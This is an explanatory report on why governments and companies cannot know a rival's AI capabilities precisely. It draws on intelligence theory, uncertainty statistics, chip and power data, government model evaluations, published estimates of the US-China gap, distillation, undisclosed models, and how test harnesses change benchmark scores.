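# The limits of knowing a rival's AI capabilities, and whether more intelligence or investment can remove them

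## What does it mean to know a rival's AI capabilities?

Estimating a rival's AI capabilities means judging what AI systems a competing state or company has, what those systems can do when used well, and what the rival will be able to build next. Governments use these estimates to set export controls on chips, plan military spending and decide whether to slow down a risky project. Companies use them to decide how fast to train and release models. The estimates carry large errors, which more spies, better analysts or more money would only partly reduce. A strategy that needs an exact figure for the rival's progress may therefore fail however much a government or company spends on intelligence.

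When advisers tell a government that its main rival is four months behind, the figure often comes from a narrow calculation. An analyst takes the rival's best public model, finds the date when a domestic model first scored as well on the same tests, and counts the months between the two releases. This compares only released models, and it measures a past gap. The government wants to know its lead, which is the time the rival would need to match current domestic capabilities. The two numbers agree only if the rival advances as fast as the leader did. If it advances at half that speed, a four-month gap means an eight-month lead. If the rival has an unreleased model that matches what the leader released a month ago, the real gap is closer to one month. An unreleased domestic model would widen the gap again.

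### From chips to an undisclosed model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one requires compute, the computing power used to train or run models, which engineers count in operations or chips. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, estimates that the compute behind the largest current models is more than ten billion times that of the largest models of 2010. The developer also needs data (text, code, images, problems with checkable answers), algorithms (the design of the model and the recipe for training it) and people who know from experience which recipes fail at large scale.

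Training then runs for weeks or months. Software adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well, and further rounds reward it for solving problems correctly. Before any customer sees the finished model, staff test it, look for dangerous behaviour, and can use it for their own coding and research. During that period it is an undisclosed model, meaning one that is in use inside the organisation that built it and unknown to outsiders. A company normally has a commercial reason to end the period by selling access, but a state project may not.

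Even after a model is released, its abilities are only partly known. In autumn 2024 OpenAI announced models that spend extra compute reasoning before they answer. Pruet and colleagues point out that this makes a model harder to assess, because it may succeed at tasks it fails at low reasoning effort once the user pays for more reasoning. A model's capability, what it can do when well used, may therefore exceed anything people have seen it do.

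### Five things one might want to know

The advisers' sentence runs together five separate objects of knowledge.

- The rival's inputs are its chips, data, algorithms, staff and money. All of these are facts today. Outsiders can see some of them, since a large data centre is hard to hide, while a training recipe can stay in a few people's heads.
- Its released models are facts too, and anyone with access can experiment on them, though tests bring out only part of what a model can do.
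- Its undisclosed models are facts that the rival knows and outsiders do not. Pruet and colleagues warn that an adversary may find it essentially impossible to see advances made inside a small data centre.
- Its intentions are facts only in part. A signed budget or a planned launch date sits in a file somewhere. What the rival's leaders would do if they fell a year behind is not in any file, and they may not know it themselves.
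- What it will be able to do later is not yet a fact at all.

Knowing one thing about a rival's AI, such as how many chips it has, is only a loose guide to another, such as how capable its models are. An exact chip count would give a good estimate of the models if capability rose smoothly with compute. Pruet and colleagues compare that case with one in which capability jumps abruptly at some level of resources. If capability rises smoothly, a four-month lead is worth about four months of ordinary progress. If it jumps, the same lead could be worth almost nothing or could be decisive, depending on whether a jump falls within those months. Nobody has established which case is correct, and none of the senior security officials and scientists Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident of predicting the outcome.

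### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence officers distinguished secrets from mysteries long before AI. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had chaired the US National Intelligence Council, wrote the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Peering into the future* (1994) and later explained the distinction to a commission reviewing the American intelligence agencies, in *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996). He described a secret as something one can steal, such as the size of the warhead on a Soviet SS-20 missile, and a mystery as a question that even the people one would steal from cannot answer, such as whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later.

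Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the same council, calls secrets "puzzles". The United States spent billions of dollars on satellites and other collection systems to find out about Soviet missiles and warheads. The missiles existed and someone in Moscow had the numbers, so spending on intelligence could help uncover them. In Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, Treverton defines a mystery as a question whose answer is contingent because it depends on the future interaction of many factors, some of them unknown. An analyst can frame such a question by identifying the factors that matter, but cannot answer it.

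In AI, the number of chips at a named site is a secret, and so is the test score of an undisclosed model. Whether a training method that nobody has tried at scale will work is a mystery, because even a spy inside the rival's laboratory could learn only what its researchers guess. Many practical questions involve both. Nye described a projection that Iran would need about ten years to make a nuclear weapon with its own resources. Even if the estimate of Iran's facilities was sound, the date could be wrong, because the break-up of the Soviet Union had put nuclear material and expertise on the black market. A projection of a rival's AI progress could be wrong for the same reason, since the rival may buy, steal or hire what the analyst assumed it would have to develop.

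Suzanne Raine, a former British Foreign Office official, rejects both terms. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The perils of predicting the future*, she instead distinguishes between the past and present, which one could in principle know, and the future, which does not yet exist. She quotes a 2004 British official review that counted an enemy's intentions among knowable things. Raine thinks intent belongs to the future, so in her view the question of whether Vladimir Putin would invade Ukraine had no right or wrong answer in January 2022. That seems too strong, because any orders already drafted that month would have been facts. A government that obtained them would have been right to change its estimate, even though Putin could still have withdrawn them.

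Her complaint about probability language is harder to dismiss. Analysts use the same probability scale for "the rival probably has a model as good as ours" and "the rival will probably have one next year". Someone with the right access could check the first claim today, but nobody can check the second yet, and whether it comes true depends partly on what the analysts' own government does in the meantime.

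### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from lack of knowledge, and aleatoric when it is inherent in the thing itself. *The use of multiple models within an organisation (2020)* illustrates both with a coin. Someone who doubts that the coin is fair can reduce this epistemic uncertainty by tossing it many times to learn its bias, but no experiment or analysis can reduce the aleatoric uncertainty about a single toss.

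The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the observer. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, define uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), also treats neither notion as absolute. A die roll, an example in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), differs from randomness built into a physical theory because it is random only for someone who does not track the die's exact motion. Uncertainty about AI progress is probably more like the die roll. An observer with unlimited knowledge of every laboratory might find little chance in AI progress, but no government has that knowledge. For a government, "irreducible" is therefore most useful as a term for uncertainty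 that would remain even with all the evidence available at the time of decision.

Lack of knowledge can also persist through any amount of evidence of the wrong kind. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. A hidden bit, J, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer can sample in two places. In the first, every observation is a fair coin flip independent of J. In the second, the observation equals J. The observer has to predict an observation in the second place using data only from the first. The uncertainty is still one bit after a million samples, but a single observation in the second place removes it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the means of getting evidence.

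The result is also a matter of degree. If a share η of the samples comes from the informative place and those samples are somewhat noisy, the number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/η. If only one in a hundred thousand reports bears on the question, an agency with a thousand reports has learned almost nothing.

Published test scores give only indirect evidence about a rival's undisclosed models. A released model establishes a minimum for what the rival can do, but not a maximum. More tests of that model will measure the minimum more exactly, but they won't show what the undisclosed models can do. An employee who talks, or an inspector with access, could provide evidence about those models.

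The distinction between secrets and mysteries therefore doesn't match the distinction between uncertainty that can be reduced and uncertainty that can't. An undisclosed model is a secret, so an answer exists, but a government without access to the laboratory may be unable to reduce its uncertainty before it has to act. Whether the rival will make a particular breakthrough next year is a mystery. Nobody knows the answer, but evidence about the rival's chip orders and hiring can change a sensible estimate of the odds, much as repeated tosses reveal a coin's bias without revealing the next toss.

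The vocabularies differ most in how they classify an ability that a model has but nobody has discovered. Under Nye's test it is a mystery, because the developer does not know about it. Under Raine's it is knowable, because the model exists. It is not really a secret, because no one is hiding it. A statistician would call the uncertainty about it reducible, though only people with access to the model can run the experiments that would reduce it.

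The statistical labels for different kinds of uncertainty can stop mattering when only one event is at stake. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* observes that someone who cares about only one coin toss faces a single uncertainty, which combines the coin's bias and the luck of the toss. A government in one AI race is in the same position. The labels help it decide where to spend, but its confidence in an estimate of "four months" has to reflect both sources of error.

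Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, apply the same terms to hidden nuclear programmes. They class uncertainty about whether a particular intelligence operation will succeed as aleatory, and uncertainty about how fast the relevant technologies are advancing as epistemic. They argue that rapid AI progress mainly increases epistemic uncertainty. In their model, tools that help a state build and conceal a weapon improve along a smooth commercial curve, while detection improves in jumps that follow crises, and the band of uncertainty widens with time. They chose the starting values themselves (20 for concealment, 50 for detection), so the model is an illustration rather than a measurement. It shows how epistemic uncertainty can grow faster than anyone reduces it, even though it is reducible by definition.

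### Two ways of closing the gap

"Closing the gap" can mean two things, and people debating a budget can switch between them without noticing. A government can spend on intelligence collection and analysis to narrow the range of its estimates, or on its own AI to catch up with the rival or pull further ahead.

Collection suits secrets, but understanding mysteries depends more on analysis, for which Nye recommended open sources and several competing teams. He had noticed that State Department analysts tended to be optimists and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts pessimists, perhaps eight times in ten, because each group worked with different customers. Comparing their estimates could expose such bias. Analysis took less than a tenth of the American intelligence budget at the time, so he thought the duplication was affordable.

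A government that spends more on its own AI may change its lead or lag, but it doesn't directly learn how capable its rival's AI is. Its researchers can still learn something relevant. Those who have trained large models can better judge what a given number of chips will produce, and they may discover the rival's methods independently. Pruet and colleagues distinguish "social secrets", such as what ministers said in a closed meeting, from "technological secrets", which a clever enough person or AI system could work out unaided. Their example is public-key cryptography, which Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered and kept private for years before it appeared in the open literature. A government that rediscovered a training method would know that the method works, but not whether the rival has it or how many chips the rival is using with it.

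Spending on intelligence and spending on AI can also work against each other. If a government doubles its AI budget in response to a four-month estimate, it gives the rival a reason to speed up, hide more, or both, and the estimate goes out of date.

### Why some of the uncertainty lasts

Four obstacles remain even for a rich and competent intelligence service.

The rival may not know the answer either. Its engineers can be wrong about what their newest model can do, and its leaders may not have decided how they would respond to a crisis. Even perfect access to their files would then leave an observer as uncertain as they are.

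A rival's AI capability next year may depend partly on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Pruet and colleagues report that reasonable experts disagree about when important breakthroughs will come, and about whether some are possible at all on the current path.

A rival hides its capabilities and reacts to attempts to measure them. Treverton writes that the threat from terrorists "depends on us", since they shape their plans to the gaps in their target's defences. A competitor in AI can likewise choose what to release once it understands how others measure it. A rival can also pretend to have capabilities it lacks. American intelligence treated Iraq's weapons as a puzzle with a technical answer and got it wrong. Treverton suggests that it might have done better to ask whether Saddam Hussein, fearing his neighbours, had reason to boast of weapons he did not have.

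Information about a rival's AI capabilities may arrive too late to use. Treverton notes that a missing piece of a puzzle usually keeps its value from one day to the next. That suited counting missiles, which stayed in service for years, but frontier models become outdated much sooner. If a government needs six months to obtain and confirm an accurate account of a rival's best model, the rival may have replaced that model by then, and a rival that started four months behind may have caught up.

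## What can be observed about a rival's AI today?

An outsider can learn a good deal about a rival's AI without spies, from chip shipments, the power lines that large data centres need, researchers' job changes, and the best models of several Chinese companies, which anyone can download. These sources provide different information, and a rival can falsify some far more easily than others.

### Chips, buildings and power

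Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train frontier models, and the United States restricts which of them its firms may sell to China. Company accounts and customs records give analysts a first count of the chips a country has bought. Analysts then add the chips its own industry makes and guess how many smugglers bring in. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China. Even if undetected smuggling had doubled China's stock, the ratio would still be eight to one.

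Chinese companies also rent chips that stay abroad, so customs records place those chips in another country. Data centres elsewhere in Asia had long sold computing time to Chinese companies, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a November 2026 Tom's Hardware news report. After the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals, Bloomberg reported idle capacity in the region, and Reuters reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had delayed its releases. The idle capacity gave analysts some indication of how much Chinese firms had been renting, but only after the rentals stopped.

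Chips also differ so much in speed that a count alone is a poor measure of computing power. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 reaches 50,000 trillion when running a trained model.

Commercial satellites can photograph a large data centre's buildings, cooling plant and electrical substation. An analyst can use the power supply to work out the most chips the site could run. For example, a site that can draw 100 megawatts could run about 67,000 chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. The owner may have installed fewer, and no photograph shows whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Faking a large site is expensive because the building and power connection have to be real, even if the chips are missing.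 Hiding compute is cheaper because a company can spread it over several smaller sites.

National electricity totals are much less useful. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which people often cite as an advantage in AI, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, according to Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that it cannot make up for the advanced chips China lacks.

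Even a good estimate of a model's training compute leaves a wide range of possible capability. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also lists estimated training compute. It estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴, about 86 times fewer, to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher, at 148.2 against 147.4. Epoch marks its Grok 4 entry "speculative", and Moonshot had six more months of the field's progress to draw on. Still, an analyst with only the compute figures would have expected Grok 4 to score much higher.

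### Papers and people

Chinese developers of downloadable models usually publish a technical report with each release. Partly for this reason, Epoch marks its entry for an early DeepSeek reasoning model "confident" and its entries for several leading American models "unknown". Outsiders may therefore know more about how Chinese developers built their models than about how the leading American developers built theirs.

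This evidence depends on what developers choose to share, and they share less than they used to. In a commentary on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, Fudan University notes that major developers have continued to cut what they disclose about training data and model size. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40. A false claim about a training method carries some risk, because other laboratories will try the method and may find that it fails, but a developer can leave out the most valuable step without that risk. Claims about spending are even harder to check. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, said it had spent about $6 million training the model that startled investors in January 2025, and no outsider could audit the accounts.

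Professional profiles, author lists and job advertisements show who works where. Qian cites research that found that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She also says that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that more and more of them stay there to work. The two accounts can both be true, since Qian's figure covers people who had already left China by 2019.

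Headcounts are fairly accurate and would be tedious to fake, but they don't predict much. DeepSeek's small staff built models that came close to those of much larger companies. Counts of raw data are also a weak guide. Qian argues that the extra data China's developers are supposed to get from its large population and state surveillance matters less because recent gains come increasingly from post-training. This stage, which comes after a model has learned to predict text, needs specialised data such as problems with checkable answers. She cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026.

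### Testing a released model

The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained internal numbers (the "weights") anyone can download. A foreign government can run such a model on its own machines for as long as it likes without the developer knowing. The developer can easily raise a model's score on public tests by training it on the questions, but it can't do that with questions it has never seen. It can always keep a better model unreleased.

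The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US government body that evaluates Chinese frontier models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It then tested the model on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) covering cyber attacks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, a list it had fixed before seeing any results.

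CAISI combines many test scores into one number using a method from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, choosing the values that best fit all the results. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that gives 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28 points, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93% of the time.

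CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which suggested a gap of only two months. The two estimates differ mostly because they rely on different tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a public mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97% and Opus 4.6 scored 92%. But V4 Pro scored only 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6, on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. On an unpublished set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46%, against 63% for Opus 4.6. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that DeepSeek could not have prepared for.

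The same thing happened with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on PortBench, level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, and about level overall with GPT-5.2 (December 2025). The evaluation also depended partly on Z.ai, whose prompt CAISI used for the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

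Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. GLM-5.2 again matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran simulated break-ins to company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this simulation as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. A model that stalls halfway through one may lack a hacking skill, or it may just lose track of a long plan.

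Two government bodies in different countries reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's skill at short cyber tasks within weeks of its release. That is very good intelligence about a foreign company's product, and it cost little.

Evaluators can learn less about a model when its weights aren't available. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 before its weights, which were due later that month. Vincent Chow (2026) reported on 22 July, in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, that the American lead over China seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told him, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

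A day later the two governments published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, so their overall cyber estimate rests on that one benchmark and has a wider margin of error than usual. Small differences in procedure also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the browser benchmark in the joint test and 21.4% in CAISI's own report that month.

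### Why the published gaps differ

Several organisations have used tests like these to estimate how far one group of models trails another. In May 2026 Epoch AI published a comparison by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of open-weight models and closed models, which users can reach only through their developers. A separate Epoch AI analysis compares Chinese and American models since 2023. In autumn 2026 Alexander Barry applied Epoch's approach to hacking skills alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, compared scores on a single public leaderboard, LiveBench, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

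| Source | Comparison | Yardstick | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 against closed models | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
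| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against US models | Nine benchmarks, two of them held out | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 against US models | Benchmarks in four domains | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| The Business Times | Top Chinese and US models, October 2026 | LiveBench | 3% of the score |

Epoch's figures of four and seven months measure different gaps. The four-month figure covers open-weight models from any country in early 2026. The seven-month figure covers Chinese models, open or closed, and averages over a period when the gap was once as wide as 14 months. The two sets of models differ because some American companies release open weights and some Chinese companies keep theirs closed.

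The gap also depends on the skill. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. It also did not expect its estimate of four to seven months to predict future gaps, because in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had recorded. Barry's later estimate is somewhat longer, which is consistent with that caution. Outside cyber, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open models trail by about seven months.

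Public tests tend to make the follower look closer to the leader than it is. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version of an open model. CAISI avoided that problem by hosting the models itself. AISI thinks its own figures slightly understate what open models can do, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

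Converting a difference in scores into months adds further error, because the same difference can come out as four, seven or more than eight months. Epoch AI's four-month estimate corresponds to 8 ECI points, which it describes as similar to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months.

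A rival's lag is hard to measure partly because companies release models only every few months, so progress comes in steps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, describes three ways to estimate the lag. An analyst can count from the release of the leading model just above the follower's score, count from the one just below it, or fit a smooth line through all the scores. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI. That falls between GPT-5, which scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6's lag is five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight months if counted from GPT-5.

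Epoch gives Kimi K2.6 a range of 148.4 to 159.3. At 14 points a year, that range spans about nine months of progress, which is longer than the lag. Some of this error probably affects all models in the same direction, so the differences between models may be more certain than their separate scores. Even so, reporting a gap of "four months" without a range overstates the precision of the estimate.

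Percentage gaps are the least informative figures, because when models already get most questions right, large differences in ability produce small differences in score. In September 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4, a gap of about 3%. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index declared the US-China gap "effectively closed" in 2026, using a similar measure. The Index showed Anthropic's best model leading by 2.7% in March and reported that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. Epoch found that an American model was at the frontier throughout the same period. By late November, Tom's Hardware was reporting that the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which had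 recently changed its mix of tests.

The evidence as a whole puts the best released Chinese models of mid-2026 roughly four to eight months behind the best released American ones. Results on tests that developers could not prepare for suggest a gap in the upper half of that range. The estimate is useful for many purposes but too imprecise for a plan that works with a six-month lead and fails with a four-month one.

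### When the follower copies the leader

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. A developer sends many questions to a rival's model, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to respond in the same way. The developer thus benefits from experiments that the rival paid for.

This can make the follower look closer than its own research would put it. Suppose the leader's research adds ten points a year to its score, and the follower's alone would add four. By copying steadily, the follower can stay five points, or six months, behind for years. An observer who sees a constant six-month gap might conclude that both sides do research at the same speed. If the leader then finds a way to stop the copying, the follower needs 15 months at its own pace to gain those five points, so the measured gap understated the lead by nine months.

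How much Chinese developers rely on distillation is disputed. According to Tom's Hardware, many observers believe it explains their fast progress, but several leading Chinese laboratories deny this. Bloomberg Intelligence instead credits growing expertise and better use of Chinese-made hardware. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results. A plausible reason is that safeguards on American companies' public models block many hacking requests, which would leave a developer copying those models with few good examples to learn from.

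American companies have since made copying harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning from users. Tom's Hardware estimates that China's lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. If it does, analysts will struggle to say why, because Washington tightened the rules on renting chips over the same period.

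Whether distillation matters depends on what the government wants to know. If it wants to know when hackers will get a downloadable model as good as today's best closed one, the measured gap is the right number, whether or not the developer used distillation. But to judge whether the rival could overtake the leader, or keep up if the leader stopped releasing models, the government needs to know how fast the rival's own research is progressing, which tests of released models don't measure.

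### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can access. *Under the Radar* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the Trump administration, puts the top companies' undisclosed models about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. The institute doesn't explain the basis for this number, so it is best read as an informed guess. The delay before public release varies. OpenAI released its o3 model four months after announcing it in December 2024. The institute thinks the delay is growing because companies now give their strongest models to selected cyber defenders before the public.

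Tests of released models give only a rough estimate of the gap between American and Chinese AI, because companies on both sides may have better models they haven't released. Suppose released Chinese models trail released American ones by seven months, and American companies hold models two months ahead of their public ones. The same test results would then fit a real gap of nine months if Chinese companies release everything as soon as they have it, or five months if they hold models four months ahead of their public ones.

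The US government knows only part of what its own companies' AI can do. An order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. But the order didn't require any particular test or make companies report particular capabilities (Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025).

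On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency, among others, develop secret tests to decide which models the scheme covers. According to the America First Policy Institute, the scheme applies only to models that a company plans to release. The order mentions judging whether models "under development" qualify, but the institute finds it unclear whether that gives officials any access during development.

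The same gap appeared ten days later, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department had learned that users could get around the models' safeguards. According to reports cited by the institute, a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no such controls. This would fit the leaked text of the order, which listed models by name.

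The institute wants companies to disclose any model that matches or beats their best, whatever its stage of development. It is arguing for a policy, so it has reason to stress how little officials know. But its strongest example is hard to dispute. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, and the institute says the US government has no visibility into it, even though it is an American company subject to American law. If a Chinese project were run the same way, foreign analysts could look at its chips, power use and staff, but they would have no model to test.

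## Can tests show everything a model can do?

If a rival released no models, foreign analysts could test one only if a spy obtained it. Suppose a spy brings back the newest model's weights, the logs of everything staff have used it for, and the scores from every internal test. The analysts would learn that the model exists, when its training ended and how it compares with the rival's older models, and they could run it as often as they liked. But they would still be unsure how much the model can do, because the developer is unsure too.

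### Eleven weeks inside a developer

In the nearest public case, Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models, to carry out an inspection. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also learned about models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three, which finished training between July and October.

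METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise it. A year of progress would equal about 16 months at the earlier rate if the low figure is right, and three years if the high one is.

Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index showed scores growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 may be lower because the early scores understated Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

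METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed, writing that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces.

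A stolen copy of Anthropic's private risk report would also have left a rival uncertain. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called that more likely too high than too low, but also described a factor above two as plausible. METR read the private version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

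Access helped METR become confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which outsiders could only have guessed. METR's uncertainty was also about the speed of research, which is harder to measure than one model's skills, though measuring those skills has its own problems.

### The software around the model

Elicitation means testers' use of prompts, tools and software to bring out what a model can do. A language model on its own only produces text, so to play a game or repair a program it needs a harness. This is software that describes the situation to the model, carries out its actions and determines how much of its earlier work the model can see.

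ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by trying moves. People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. This "puzzled" OpenAI's staff, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), because the same model had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed.

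The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

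Two months later, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

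| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A tester who used the Standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that can solve nearly every game. To avoid this mistake, the tester needed to know which settings suited the model. A bigger testing budget would not have prevented it, because the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

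ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with its developer's own tools. Scores from the two are not directly comparable. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the publication's own news coverage had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%.

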